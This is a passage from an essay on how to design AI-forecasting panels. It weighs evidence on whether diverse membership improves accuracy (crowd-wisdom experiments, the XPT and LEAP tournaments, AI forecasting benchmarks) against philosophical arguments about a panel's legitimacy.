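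*Genetically-diverse crowds are wiser* points the other way. It reports two experiments, with 602 participants in total, in which twins made numerical judgments. Pairs of unrelated people were more accurate than pairs of twins. But twins usually share a home and a school as well as genes, so the result may reflect upbringing more than genetics. The comparison is also extreme, since forecasting panels are unlikely to be made up of siblings.

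These experiments used lay participants and everyday topics, and specialists forecasting AI might behave differently. The results still cast serious doubt on using gender, age or ethnicity as a proxy for differences in forecasting error. An organiser who argues that including a particular demographic group would improve accuracy should be able to name a question on which that group's average forecast differs noticeably from everyone else's, and give a reason to think the truth lies between the two.

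### Political and cognitive diversity

Politically mixed crowds sometimes meet the conditions. The Association for Psychological Science's *Crowding Out Falsehoods* describes research by Martel and colleagues on groups of ordinary people who check whether news content is misleading. Democrats and Republicans are both more likely to flag content from the other side, but these biases are roughly symmetrical, so they largely cancel in a politically balanced crowd. De Oliveira Chen and Nisbett's account would predict this, since party affects the judgment and the two parties err in opposite directions. The same symmetry may not hold between optimists and sceptics about AI, who may both expect too little progress or both expect too much.

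The largest study in favour of political diversity is about writing rather than forecasting. In *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds* (2017), Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues examined about 400,000 teams of Wikipedia editors. They scored each editor from −1 (most liberal) to +1 (most conservative), based on how much text they had added to articles on American liberalism and on American conservatism. A team's polarisation was the variance of its members' scores. A machine-learning model rated the quality of each article on a six-step scale.

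More polarised teams wrote better articles on politics, social issues and even science. After controlling for article length, number of edits and several other features, Shi and colleagues estimated that a one-unit increase in polarisation multiplied the odds of a higher quality rating by about 19 for articles on politics and by about 2 for articles on social issues and science.

The figure of 19 is for a one-unit increase in variance, which is a huge change on this scale. A variance of 1 would need half the team at each political extreme, and the variance across all editors of political articles was only 0.04. If the regression used the raw variance, a more realistic increase of 0.04 would raise the odds for a political article by about 12%. Editors also chose which articles to work on, so articles that were already good may have attracted editors from both camps.

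Shi and colleagues looked for a mechanism in the pages where editors discuss their changes. Polarised teams argued at greater length, about fewer topics and in more varied language, and they appealed more often to Wikipedia's rules, such as the one requiring a neutral point of view. Their discussions were also less prone to flare-ups. The improvement is closer to Hong and Page's problem solving than to averaging, because an editor can delete a bad sentence and keep a good one. A forecasting panel might benefit in a similar way if its members wrote a shared account of the evidence before giving their numbers.

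An experiment by Joshua Becker, Damon Centola and colleagues complicates the case for politically mixed panels. Participants answered politically charged factual questions, and George Washington University's *Echo Chambers May Not Be as Dangerous as You Think* reports that exchanging views in a well-designed network improved understanding of contentious topics even among people from the same political camp. The researchers had earlier found that a network of Democrats and Republicans could improve both groups' understanding of issues such as climate change. Like-minded people can therefore correct some of one another's mistakes, presumably because they still know different things. *Collective wisdom in polarized groups* combines a simulation with experiments, and concludes that differences across the political spectrum in how people express and respond to knowledge can make a group wiser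 or less wise, depending on who is connected to whom.

Experiments that varied how people think give the accuracy argument better support. *Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity* reports three experiments in which some participants made judgments intuitively and others analytically. Crowds that combined both kinds of judgment were more accurate than crowds with only one kind or crowds of people who had received no instructions on how to think. The benefit grew with crowd size until it levelled off. The first two experiments also measured the correlation between judges' errors, which was lower for an intuitive and an analytical judge than for two judges of the same type.

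In the third experiment, analytical judgments were individually more accurate than intuitive ones, but mixed crowds still beat purely analytical crowds, which is consistent with the newcomer rule. An AI panel might copy this design by mixing members who extrapolate trends in test scores with members who start from what the systems still can't do. Both kinds of forecaster could come from the same profession, and recruiting by country or discipline would not distinguish them.

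### Groups that search and discuss before forecasting

Pescetelli, Rutherford and Rahwan (2021), in *Modularity and composite diversity affect the collective gathering of information online*, came closest to testing a real forecasting panel. They surveyed 193 people on 29 traits, including age, education, politics, friends' politics, recent travel and performance on a test of reflective thinking. They then took the half of the sample closest to the centre on all 29 traits combined, and randomly assigned those people to work with either the quarter of the sample most similar to them or the quarter least similar. Some worked in one large group of about 25 and others in several small groups of about five.

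Participants forecast eight geopolitical events from a competition run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. For each event, they gave a quick first answer, revised it after searching online, and then discussed the event in a group chat. Each group agreed on a joint forecast, and each member also gave a private final one. The researchers took the median within each group and, where there were several small groups, combined those medians. The errors below are for the private final forecasts, estimated with a statistical model. They use a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, where an answer of 50% always scores 0.5.

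| Members | One large group | Several small groups |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to one another | 0.160 | 0.070 |
| Dissimilar | 0.091 | 0.101 |

Diversity reduced the error by more than 40% in the large groups but increased it by a similar proportion in the small ones. The best result came from several small groups of similar people. Keeping groups apart stops one member's mistake from spreading to everyone, and here it worked at least as well as recruiting different kinds of members.

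Panel organisers should not rely heavily on these figures. Each condition had only one large group, so the comparison between 0.160 and 0.091 involves just two groups answering eight questions, and in most of those questions the event did not happen. Pescetelli and colleagues report that neither the effect of diversity nor its interaction with group size remained statistically significant after a standard correction for testing several hypotheses, and they had not predicted the direction of the interaction.

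They suggest that a large diverse group is more likely to include somebody who happens to know the subject, for instance that a *loya jirga* is a grand assembly in Afghanistan. This fits the example of the panel member who knows about electrical transformers. But they acknowledge that it doesn't explain why diversity seemed to hurt the small groups, or why the differences mostly appeared after the online search and the discussion.

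Their result on information is more useful for understanding shared error. People with similar traits were more likely than others to make correlated forecasts only after the online search. The researchers suspect that similar people find similar things online, although they had not predicted this result either and ask for a replication. If they are right, traits affect accuracy mainly by influencing what members read, and an organiser might do better to vary that directly, for example by giving members different background material.

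Reading diverse views may not be enough to make individual forecasters more accurate. *Exposure to Similar vs. Diverse Perspectives in Forecasting Tournaments* (Chen, 2023), an undergraduate thesis at the University of Pennsylvania, used data from 518 members of the public who forecast figures such as carbon dioxide concentrations and the US poverty rate. After giving their own answers, participants saw forecasts and reasoning from five supposed teammates, which Chen had adapted from experts' responses. Chen randomly assigned participants to see either similar or diverse views. The diversity of the views had no significant effect on the accuracy of the one-year forecasts. People who saw similar views changed their predictions more often, probably because the teammates' agreement made them more convincing. The thesis measured individual accuracy, though, and a diverse panel's average forecast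 could be more accurate even if no member learned anything from the others.

### Experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) included forecasts about AI. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons or biology. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering within their own field were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

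The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts, a gain that would move someone from the middle of the field to roughly the 84th percentile. This comparison is between a group and its members, so it doesn't show that the panel's variety caused the gain. A median taken over the superforecasters alone might have gained about as much. To test whether diversity helped, we would need to compare the mixed median with the medians of equally large groups of experts only and superforecasters only.

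Even the combined forecast did not beat a simple rule that extended the existing trend, and individual forecasters did worse than both this rule and one that predicted no change. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that the questions suited such rules, because many concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse than either rule, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly at the 3rd percentile. Opening a panel to the public can therefore bring in much weaker forecasters, who would have to make quite different errors from the other members to be worth including on grounds of accuracy.

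The two groups differed on AI, among other subjects. The table shows the average probability each group assigned to the actual results on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The last column shows the probability an equal mix of the two groups would have given.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Equal mix |
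|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 15.35% |
| MMLU (knowledge across many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 16.1% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 31.8% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 5.45% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 17.2% |

For the Olympiad, the superforecasters' 2.3% gives a Brier score of (1 − 0.023)², or about 0.95. The experts' 8.6% gives 0.84, and the equal mix gives 0.89. A mixed panel would therefore have done better than a panel of superforecasters and worse than a panel of experts. Little of this is due to diversity. By Page's identity, the mix's score is the average of the two groups' scores, 0.895, minus the variance of their forecasts, 0.001, so mixing gains only 0.001 over picking a group at random. The experts' forecast was nearly four times the superforecasters', but on the scale of the Brier score both were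 close to zero and far from the truth.

The mixture does better under the logarithmic score. The superforecasters score −3.77, the experts −2.45 and the mixture −2.91, which is 0.2 better than the average of the two groups. This rule rewards the experts much more for giving a somewhat higher probability to an outcome that both groups thought unlikely. The order of the three stays the same, however, so a panel of only AI experts would still have done better than the mixture.

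If AI had failed to win gold, the superforecasters' Brier score would have been 0.0005 and the mixture's 0.003. So superforecasters could have protected themselves against being wrong about AI by moving their forecasts some way towards the experts', and their score would have been only slightly worse if AI had failed.

On climate technology, the superforecasters did better than the experts. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram, compared with the experts' $3.50 and an actual cost of $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, superforecasters predicted 0.32 million tonnes a year and experts 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. An equal mix of the two groups would again have landed between their forecasts and far from the actual figure.

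In all six cases, the superforecasters expected less technological progress than the experts did, so they were further off where progress was fast and closer where it was slow. Both groups erred in the same direction each time, so their errors could not cancel out. The institute picked these cases as notable surprises, and they are not a representative sample of the 38 questions. Still, they suggest a more modest reason for mixing the two groups. An organiser in 2022 had no good way to know that experts would do better on AI and worse on hydrogen, and a mixed panel guaranteed that the organiser would not be relying only on the less accurate group on either subject. Mixing the groups makes the worst outcome less bad without making the average outcome much better.

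### LEAP's professions and the Riemann hypothesis

LEAP deliberately includes several professions, but they rarely disagreed, so a panel drawn from any one profession would usually have reported about the same median. Murphy and colleagues found clearer differences between the experts and the public, who expected slower progress on most questions. Superforecasters expected slightly less progress than the experts overall.

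The panel's forecast about the Millennium Prize Problems is an early test of whether this agreement was a sign of accuracy. The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered prizes for solving these seven mathematics problems since 2000, and only one had been solved at the time of the survey. LEAP asked whether AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, one of them by the end of 2027, 2030 or 2040. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave probabilities of 10%, 20% and 60% for the three dates. The survey closed in mid-September 2025, with answers from 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 policy researchers. These four groups, the superforecasters and the public all gave largely similar forecasts.

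Fourteen months later, in November 2026, an AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems. If the proof alone settles the question, the answer is yes for all three dates, and the median forecasts have Brier scores of 0.81 for 2027, 0.64 for 2030 and 0.16 for 2040. A forecast of 50% would score 0.25, so the panel would have done worse than that for 2027 and 2030 and better for 2040.

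The scores depend on what counts as solving a prize problem. Many of the experts with low forecasts thought the 2027 and 2030 dates were almost impossible to meet because the Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize. If the question requires the prize itself, a proof from November 2026 can't count by the end of 2027, and the 10% forecast gets an excellent score of 0.01. Some of the panel's caution may therefore have been about the waiting period rather than the pace of AI progress.

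The written reasons suggest that this was only part of the explanation. Experts with low forecasts also argued that the problems needed deep new concepts that the current kind of AI could not produce, and that people had solved only one of the seven in 25 years. One cited the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from being able to contribute anything serious. Experts with high forecasts often cited Google DeepMind's chief executive, who had said that the company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems. That problem turned out to be about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. So some of the optimists were right about the broad question, but their reason concerned a different problem.

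Judging by the median forecasts, panellists from different professions seem to have shared the same error. The median forecast in every profession was that a solution by 2027 was unlikely, so changing the relative weights of economists and computer scientists would not have changed the headline forecast much. The useful disagreement was within the professions. A quarter of the experts gave at least a 50% chance of success by 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less. A panel recruited for its differences of opinion about AI could have included more of the optimists, although an organiser in 2025 would have needed some reason to trust them over the others.

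One surprise can't establish that the panel was badly calibrated. The evidence for shared error is that the surprises went in the same direction. The 2022 participants underestimated AI on all four tests in the table above, and LEAP's median expert underestimated progress on a hard programming benchmark and on FrontierMath. But these results aren't independent. If AI improves faster than expected at mathematics and programming, forecasters will be wrong about many related questions at once, and counting each question as separate evidence exaggerates how much we have learned.

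A fairer test would compare the four professions' errors across many resolved questions on different subjects. LEAP also asked about employment, electricity, drug discovery and self-driving taxis, where fast progress in the laboratory may take years to have much effect. The earliest deadline for many of these questions is around the end of 2027. The economists could be more accurate than the computer scientists on employment, for instance, or the professions could have made the same mistakes there too.

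### Machine forecasters as rivals and panel members

An organiser who cares only about scored accuracy could use AI systems instead of recruiting more people, since some have matched superforecasters on ForecastBench. Its questions are about future events. Some come from prediction platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus, and a computer generates the rest from regularly updated data such as share prices and economic statistics. In the July 2026 results from the Forecasting Research Institute, Cassi AI's system ranked first, and systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were also statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. On the questions from prediction platforms, Cassi's system was the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast.

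"Statistically indistinguishable" means that the data fail to rule out equal accuracy, not that they demonstrate it. For Google DeepMind's system, the institute gives a p-value of 0.14, which means that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the observed one would turn up about 14% of the time. The case for equality is better for Cassi, whose p-value is 0.41. The institute also warns that it last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to extrapolate statistically to compare them with newer systems.

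Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts, objected strongly in *Not So Fast*. It argues that the benchmark compares steadily improving machines with a July 2024 snapshot of people who worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. Superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams, and the company cites randomised trials in which teams beat individuals. It also complains that a sports database can settle some of the supposedly harder questions, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo.

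The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but its complaint about the old baseline is sound. The institute accepts that its extrapolation is becoming less reliable. The objection about teamwork is weaker for the kind of panel discussed here, because LEAP's members also fill in surveys. Superforecasters working alone are therefore a reasonable approximation of what such a panel would otherwise get.

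Good Judgment's most important objection, for a panel whose members should make different errors, is that models may copy market prices. In earlier ForecastBench results, forecasts from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 correlated at 0.994 with the prediction-market prices it had been given. A model that repeats the market price can get a very good score, but it adds nothing to a panel that already has the price. Ten different models that all rely on that price would add almost nothing either, even if each came from a different company.

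Good Judgment also points to a *Financial Times* test on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system relied heavily on market-based trackers and did about as well as the market. Before the Fed cut rates at its September 2025 meeting, superforecasters gave a cut a 100% chance, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI system dipped below 90% before catching up. The company presents this as evidence of human judgment, but a forecast of 89% would have had a Brier score of only 0.012, where 0 is perfect. A forecast of 100% also risks an infinite loss under the logarithmic score, and one correct prediction can't show that the risk was worth taking.

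Results from Metaculus, a forecasting platform that runs regular contests between AI systems and professional forecasters, were less favourable to the AI systems. The platform hides the professionals' forecasts, so the systems cannot copy them. *AI forecasting in 2026* lists the professionals' lead for four successive quarters. It was 11.3 points in the third quarter of 2024 and 20.0 points in the second quarter of 2025, so the systems were not catching up at that stage. The same article casts doubt on papers that claim parity after testing models on past events, because information about the outcome can leak into the test. According to *FutureEval spring results*, the professionals were still ahead in the spring of 2026. The two benchmarks' results may differ because of the questions, the quality of the human forecasters or how recently they forecast.

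By the newcomer rule, a machine can improve a panel's mean without beating the superforecasters if some of its errors differ from theirs. Good Judgment has argued for combining superforecasters with AI. The leading machines already contain a kind of panel. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then reviews the reasoning and gives a final answer. The leaderboard ranks whole systems, so it can't separate the benefit of using several models from the benefit of better searching.

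Questions about AI progress are also a harder test of independence than most. Forecasters often have no market price to copy, which removes one source of shared error, but language models learn largely from what people have written. Until recently, people wrote that an AI solution to a famous mathematical problem was probably many years away. A language model that had learned this view in 2025 would have made the same mistake as LEAP's median expert.

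## What it means for a forecasting panel to be legitimate

A forecasting panel has perceived legitimacy if people accept its advice and warranted legitimacy if they should accept it. Even a perfect scoring record would not establish either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) traces the idea of legitimacy as acceptance to the sociologist Max Weber, who thought a regime was legitimate if people believed in it. They might believe in it because it had existed for a long time, because they had faith in its leaders or because they trusted its laws. A forecasting panel can similarly win belief through long service, a famous chair or published rules.

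Other philosophers look for a standard that an institution has to meet whatever people believe about it. The political theorist David Beetham takes a middle position. He argues that power is legitimate when it can be justified in terms of people's own beliefs. Suppose citizens believe that advisers shouldn't take money from companies they might help to regulate, and they accept a panel without knowing that an AI company pays its members. The panel fails Beetham's test even though citizens accept it.

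These theories concern states, which issue commands and enforce them. A forecasting panel only gives advice, so its legitimacy depends on whether officials may properly base decisions on that advice. This depends partly on what they are deciding. A ministry needs less justification for using a forecast to plan its own training budget than for using the same forecast to ban a product.

### Legitimacy, trust and credibility

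People often use several related words as if they meant legitimacy. The table gives an example of how a panel could lack each quality.

| Quality | What it means for a panel | How a panel could lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Its forecasts bear on a decision that somebody faces | It forecasts a test score that no ministry uses |
| Credibility | People think its methods are technically sound | Readers suspect that its members just guessed |
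| Perceived legitimacy | People accept it as a proper source of advice | A government ignores it because it has no members from that part of the world |
| Warranted legitimacy | It deserves that acceptance | It hides its members' financial interests |
| Trust | People count on its members' competence and good faith | People suspect members of shading their answers |
| Trustworthiness | Its members really are competent and honest | Members do shade their answers |

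Trust is more than reliance. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* cites the philosopher Karen Jones, who argues that we can rely on machinery but can trust only things with wills, including firms and government bodies. An official might rely on a panel's median forecast as she would on a thermometer, because it has worked before. She trusts the organisers if she counts on them not to quietly drop questions the panel got wrong.

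The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues in Gresham College's *What makes a Good Auditor?* that trust is valuable to those who place it only if they place it well, although misplaced trust can be quite valuable to people who deceive others. On her view, nobody can obtain trust directly, because the other party chooses whether to give it. A panel's organiser can therefore only be trustworthy and provide good evidence of it.

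A trustworthy panel can still lack warranted legitimacy. If a minister secretly asks six honest and capable employees of an AI company to forecast the effects of a law on that company, their forecasts may be excellent, but citizens would still have a fair complaint about how the minister chose the advisers.

### Why governments use some advice and ignore the rest

Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, studied how scientific knowledge reached decision-makers in four fields: water management on the US Great Plains, El Niño forecasting, crop research and North Atlantic fisheries. They concluded that advice has to be salient (relevant), credible and legitimate to influence anybody. They define legitimacy more narrowly than the table does, as a user's belief that the process was unbiased and fair and took account of different people's values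 and concerns. All three qualities are perceptions in their framework, so their research can't establish that a body deserves acceptance.

They argue that each quality has a threshold, and that extra of one can't make up for too little of another. The Global Biodiversity Assessment lacked salience. It was intended for the countries that had signed the UN biodiversity convention, but they had little interest in the questions its scientists asked and largely ignored it. The early Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had a legitimacy problem because participants from developing countries began to question how few scientists and perspectives from those countries it included.

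Efforts to increase one quality can help or harm the others. Including scientists from developing countries may add knowledge that an assessment had missed, making it both more credible and more legitimate. But wider participation can make the science look tainted by politics. Cash and colleagues note that people who can't evaluate technical work often judge it by who took part or whether the organisation was right before. A diverse membership could therefore make a panel seem more credible without making it more accurate.

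A later article from the same research, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), reports that advice is more likely to be effective when all three qualities rise together. *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization* uses the same framework to examine how the design of expert committees affects their advice. The 2003 article draws on more than 30 case studies, according to *Volcano alert level systems*. Case studies can show what goes wrong, but they rarely isolate one cause. The Pacific El Niño centre that Cash and colleagues described as a success involved local managers, but it also used their rainfall and streamflow data, held regular workshops and gave forecasts for particular islands. Any of these might explain why people used it.

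The closest current test for AI is the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which first met in March 2026. Its forty experts review existing research instead of collecting numerical forecasts. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026), Tony Oweke distinguishes political legitimacy from scientific credibility. He writes that governments grant political legitimacy to bodies they see as responsive to their priorities and representative of different countries, while scientific credibility depends on rigorous methods, independence and the freedom to present evidence that governments dislike. Too much government involvement can compromise the science, but complete isolation from governments can make it irrelevant.

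Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. In the negotiations over the new panel, that bloc wanted governments to have more say in nominating experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Both sides could claim to be defending legitimacy, the bloc by giving governments a voice and the richer countries by keeping politics out. Oweke says that legitimacy now requires transparent decisions about procedure, visible independence and diverse perspectives in the panel's reports. A varied membership wouldn't meet the last requirement if the reports left out the minority's views.

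### The practical argument for legitimacy

Much of the case for diverse panels on grounds of legitimacy is practical. It has four premises:

1. A forecast does good only if decision-makers use it.
2. Decision-makers reject forecasts from panels that exclude their side.
3. If a panel includes their side, they accept its forecasts.
4. Accepting the forecasts improves their decisions.

Forecasts do good mainly by being used, but a forecast that nobody acts on can still show, once the organiser scores it, which members to listen to next time. People also use forecasts for more than making decisions. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people mostly use estimates of extinction risk to signal that some group of experts is worried, which hardly requires a number.

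The IPCC's early years give some support to the claim that people reject panels that exclude them. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) likewise argues that scientific rigour alone won't win over the world's governments, and that an assessment needs meaningful representation of different perspectives. The paper drew on a workshop of experts in AI and international relations, so this is informed opinion, not a measurement. People also ignore forecasts for reasons that more diverse forecasters would not fix. For example, farmers in southern Africa made little use of El Niño forecasts because the forecasts arrived late, were hard to interpret and often called for changes that the farmers might not have been able to make.

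Including a country in a panel doesn't guarantee that its government will accept the panel, even if leaving it out guarantees rejection. Cash and colleagues note that new participants can reduce legitimacy if other users don't think they belong there. According to Oweke, governments widely agreed that the UN panel should be independent of big technology companies, yet four of its forty experts have their main jobs at such companies in the United States, which may reassure the industry but worry everyone else.

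A new member may also have little visible influence on the forecast. In the earlier example of nine forecasters, adding a tenth who answered 2052 moved the median only from 2032 to 2032.5. If that member was there to represent sceptics, other sceptics could reasonably feel that the panel had invited their representative and then ignored that person's answer.

Accepting a forecast improves a decision only if the forecast changes the decision and is better than what the decision-maker would otherwise have used. Suppose a ministry can spend $10 million on preparations that would prevent a $100 million loss if some event happens. Preparing is worthwhile if the event's probability is above 10%. The true probability is 20% and the ministry's own guess is 15%, so it would prepare. If it instead accepted a popular panel's forecast of 5%, it would not prepare, and its expected cost would rise from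 $10 million to $20 million. A forecast of 60% is much further from the truth, but the ministry would still prepare and would lose nothing by accepting it.

A panel's practical value is roughly the chance that decision-makers use its forecasts multiplied by how much the forecasts improve their decisions. If officials use a narrow panel for 30% of decisions and gain $10 million each time, it is worth an average of $3 million per decision. A more diverse but less accurate panel that they use for 60% of decisions, gaining $6 million each time, is worth $3.6 million. So an organiser can sometimes justify giving up some accuracy to gain acceptance. But if a panel's forecasts make decisions worse, wider acceptance increases the harm.

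People can also accept a number without agreeing on what it means. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the probability of AI doom at only 15%. This bewildered experts, and Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve the label for someone whose estimate was about a thousand times lower.

### Reasons that people can accept

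The moral version of the argument holds that a government owes the people it binds reasons they can accept. This version doesn't depend on whether anyone will use the forecast. Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, defends a principle of this kind. He argues that some people do know better than others what a government should do, but that it's a fallacy to infer that they should be in charge. Even if an expert is right, we can still ask "what makes you boss?" Patients usually submit to doctors because they consent to treatment, but most citizens have never consented to their government.

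Estlund requires a justification that is acceptable to all "qualified" points of view. He doesn't require one that everybody accepts, since that would give a veto to people who are crazy or vicious, but a point of view can be qualified even if it is mistaken. In his example, a state may not coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine, even if the Pope has a direct line to God's will.

Narayanan and Kapoor apply a similar principle to forecasts of extinction from AI. They think the use of power must be justified to be legitimate, and that a state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. So they want officials to be able to explain the probabilities they act on. Explanation matters most when a policy imposes heavy and uneven burdens, as restricting the open release of AI models would. It matters less for forecasts of technical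 milestones and for lower-stakes policies such as preparing for economic disruption.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. An insurer can point to past accidents among similar drivers. Astronomers can combine a physical model with records of thousands of small asteroid impacts to estimate the chance of a large one. A forecaster with neither past cases nor a model can offer only a personal judgment. They argue that extinction from AI has no close precedent and no reliable model, so the published probabilities are guesses and too weak a basis for restricting anybody.

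One reader objected in a comment on the essay that, because the risk is uncertain, policies should also be helpful if it turns out to be high. The essay places the burden of proof on those who want to restrict freedom. That rule is reasonable for ordinary products but less convincing when one group's freedom may endanger everybody else, because people can also reasonably reject a risk that others impose on them. Estlund's principle doesn't settle the dispute, since he leaves open which points of view count as qualified.

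Diversity alone doesn't give officials an explanation for a forecast. If twenty people have a hunch that the probability is 5%, recruiting another twenty from other countries who share the hunch means more people support the forecast, but nobody has given officials a reason for it.

An aggregate forecast can be even harder to explain than an individual one. Suppose three panel members each estimate the probability that a powerful kind of AI will exist by some date, and the probability that it would cause a disaster if it existed. Each member's overall forecast is the product of the two.

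| | AI exists by the date | Disaster if it exists | Overall forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Member B | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Member C | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Median | 90% | 90% | 9% |

The panel's median forecast is 9%, but its median answers to the two underlying questions imply 81%. An official who announced the 9% figure couldn't defend it by citing the panel's median answers to those questions. Members A and B agree on the figure for opposite reasons. More diverse panels are probably more prone to this problem, because their members are more likely to reach similar forecasts for different reasons.

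Estlund discusses a similar puzzle in which most members of a university committee think a candidate is excellent at teaching and most think she is excellent at research, but only a minority thinks she is excellent at both. Such results don't trouble him. If he were seriously ill and a medical panel's majority vote were the best way to choose a treatment, he wouldn't care whether the panel's votes were consistent. That is sensible for a patient choosing for himself, but an official who has to justify a restriction to other people has more reason to care about consistency.

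Diversity can still help with explanation if members write down their reasons and challenge one another's. Reasons that have survived criticism from the other camp are more likely to be acceptable to that camp's supporters outside the panel. If optimists and sceptics about AI both arrive at 20% from similar evidence, critics can't easily dismiss the figure as one group's ideology. In both cases, though, the public needs to see the reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the 2022 tournament's extinction figures but praise it for publishing its participants' reasoning at length. They think policymakers should ignore surveys that present only aggregate numbers.

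### Whether facts need representatives

The main objection to the argument is that forecasts are about facts. People with different interests need representatives in a legislature because it decides who gets what, but a model's score on a mathematics test next December doesn't depend on anybody's interests. If a panel of twelve Californians forecasts that score best, a citizen of Kenya loses nothing by having no compatriot on the panel, and may be worse off if the organiser replaces a good forecaster with a worse one from Nairobi.

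The usual reply is that values enter even factual research. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argues this from inductive risk, the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. For a given toxicology experiment, a stricter standard of statistical significance means fewer false alarms about harmless chemicals but more failures to detect dangerous ones. Choosing a standard therefore involves judging which error is worse, and the evidence alone can't settle that.

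Douglas considers an objection from the philosophers Richard Jeffrey and Ernan McMullin, who thought that the people who use the science should weigh the consequences of error. The objection is unusually strong for forecasting panels, because their members only have to state a probability, not accept or reject a hypothesis, and proper scoring rules reward honesty. If a member believes the chance of a disaster is 5% but reports 15% because missing a disaster would be terrible, the expected Brier score gets worse by 0.01. An official using the forecast also gets a misleading number and may add a safety margin to a figure that already contains one.

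Douglas replies that scientists make risky choices long before they reach a conclusion, for example about which data to count, and that users never see many of these choices. Organisers of forecasting panels make similar choices when they decide which questions to ask, how to define outcomes and which figures to put in the headline.

How a question defines its terms can matter more than the forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a Metaculus question about whether machines would match human intelligence before 2040. The aggregate forecast was 96%, and they agreed with it. They still didn't think the matter should be a global priority, because the question defined intelligence by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. A trade union might prefer a question about wages, and a defence ministry might prefer one about weapons.

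The best headline figure depends on how much harm errors in each direction do, so anyone who reports only the median is in effect choosing for their readers. On LEAP's question about working hours, the experts' typical median forecast was 18% and their typical 75th percentile was 28%. The median is the right planning figure for a ministry that loses as much from each point too high as from each point too low. If each point too low does three times as much harm, the ministry should plan for the 75th percentile, which minimises its expected loss.

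So values enter a panel's work mostly through the people who write the questions and the reports. This is a good argument for involving a wide range of people in those tasks, but a much weaker one for diversity among the members who make the forecasts. Cash and colleagues found roughly this division of labour in southwest Nebraska. Farmers and state water managers chose the questions, such as what a cap on pumping would do to the aquifer, while government and university scientists built the model. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, similarly said that researchers should start with questions policymakers care about (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026).

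*The scope and force of epistemic risk* (2016), a philosopher's blog post, discusses Joyce Havstad's worry that if inductive risk, the risk of error, is everywhere, pointing it out doesn't help us find the decisions that need a debate about values. A forecasting panel could deal with this by asking whether people with opposed interests would want different wordings of a forecasting question. Nobody has much reason to fight over how to round a test score, but employers and unions would probably disagree about what counts as a job lost to AI.

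### Good procedures or good results

A panel might deserve acceptance because its procedure was fair or because its forecasts are good. Estlund argues that fairness can't be enough, because flipping a coin is also fair. A coin flip treats everyone equally, since nobody can influence the outcome, and it costs much less than an election. We prefer elections partly because we expect voters to choose better than a coin flip would.

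Estlund doesn't think authority requires the best possible results either. He uses the example of a jury trial, where a jailer shouldn't release a prisoner just because he privately disagrees with the verdict. The verdict binds the jailer even if it is wrong, but it wouldn't if juries decided at random. Estlund concludes that democratic decisions have authority because the procedure does better than chance and is the most reliable one acceptable to all qualified points of view. Other procedures may be more accurate but not acceptable to all of them.

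Estlund and Landemore (2018), in *The Epistemic Value of Democratic Deliberation*, describe a more ambitious view that Hélène Landemore has defended elsewhere. She argues that including more people in a discussion makes it more likely that they think in different ways, and that these differences matter more for a group's intelligence than its members' average ability. If so, inclusive procedures would also produce the best results, and legitimacy and accuracy would not conflict. But the argument relies on Hong and Page's theorem about problem solvers, which doesn't carry over to averaged forecasts. Estlund and Landemore themselves distinguish problem solving from prediction. They say that majority rule suits prediction better than deliberation does, and that forecasters with equally good evidence for different models should preserve their disagreement rather than seek consensus.

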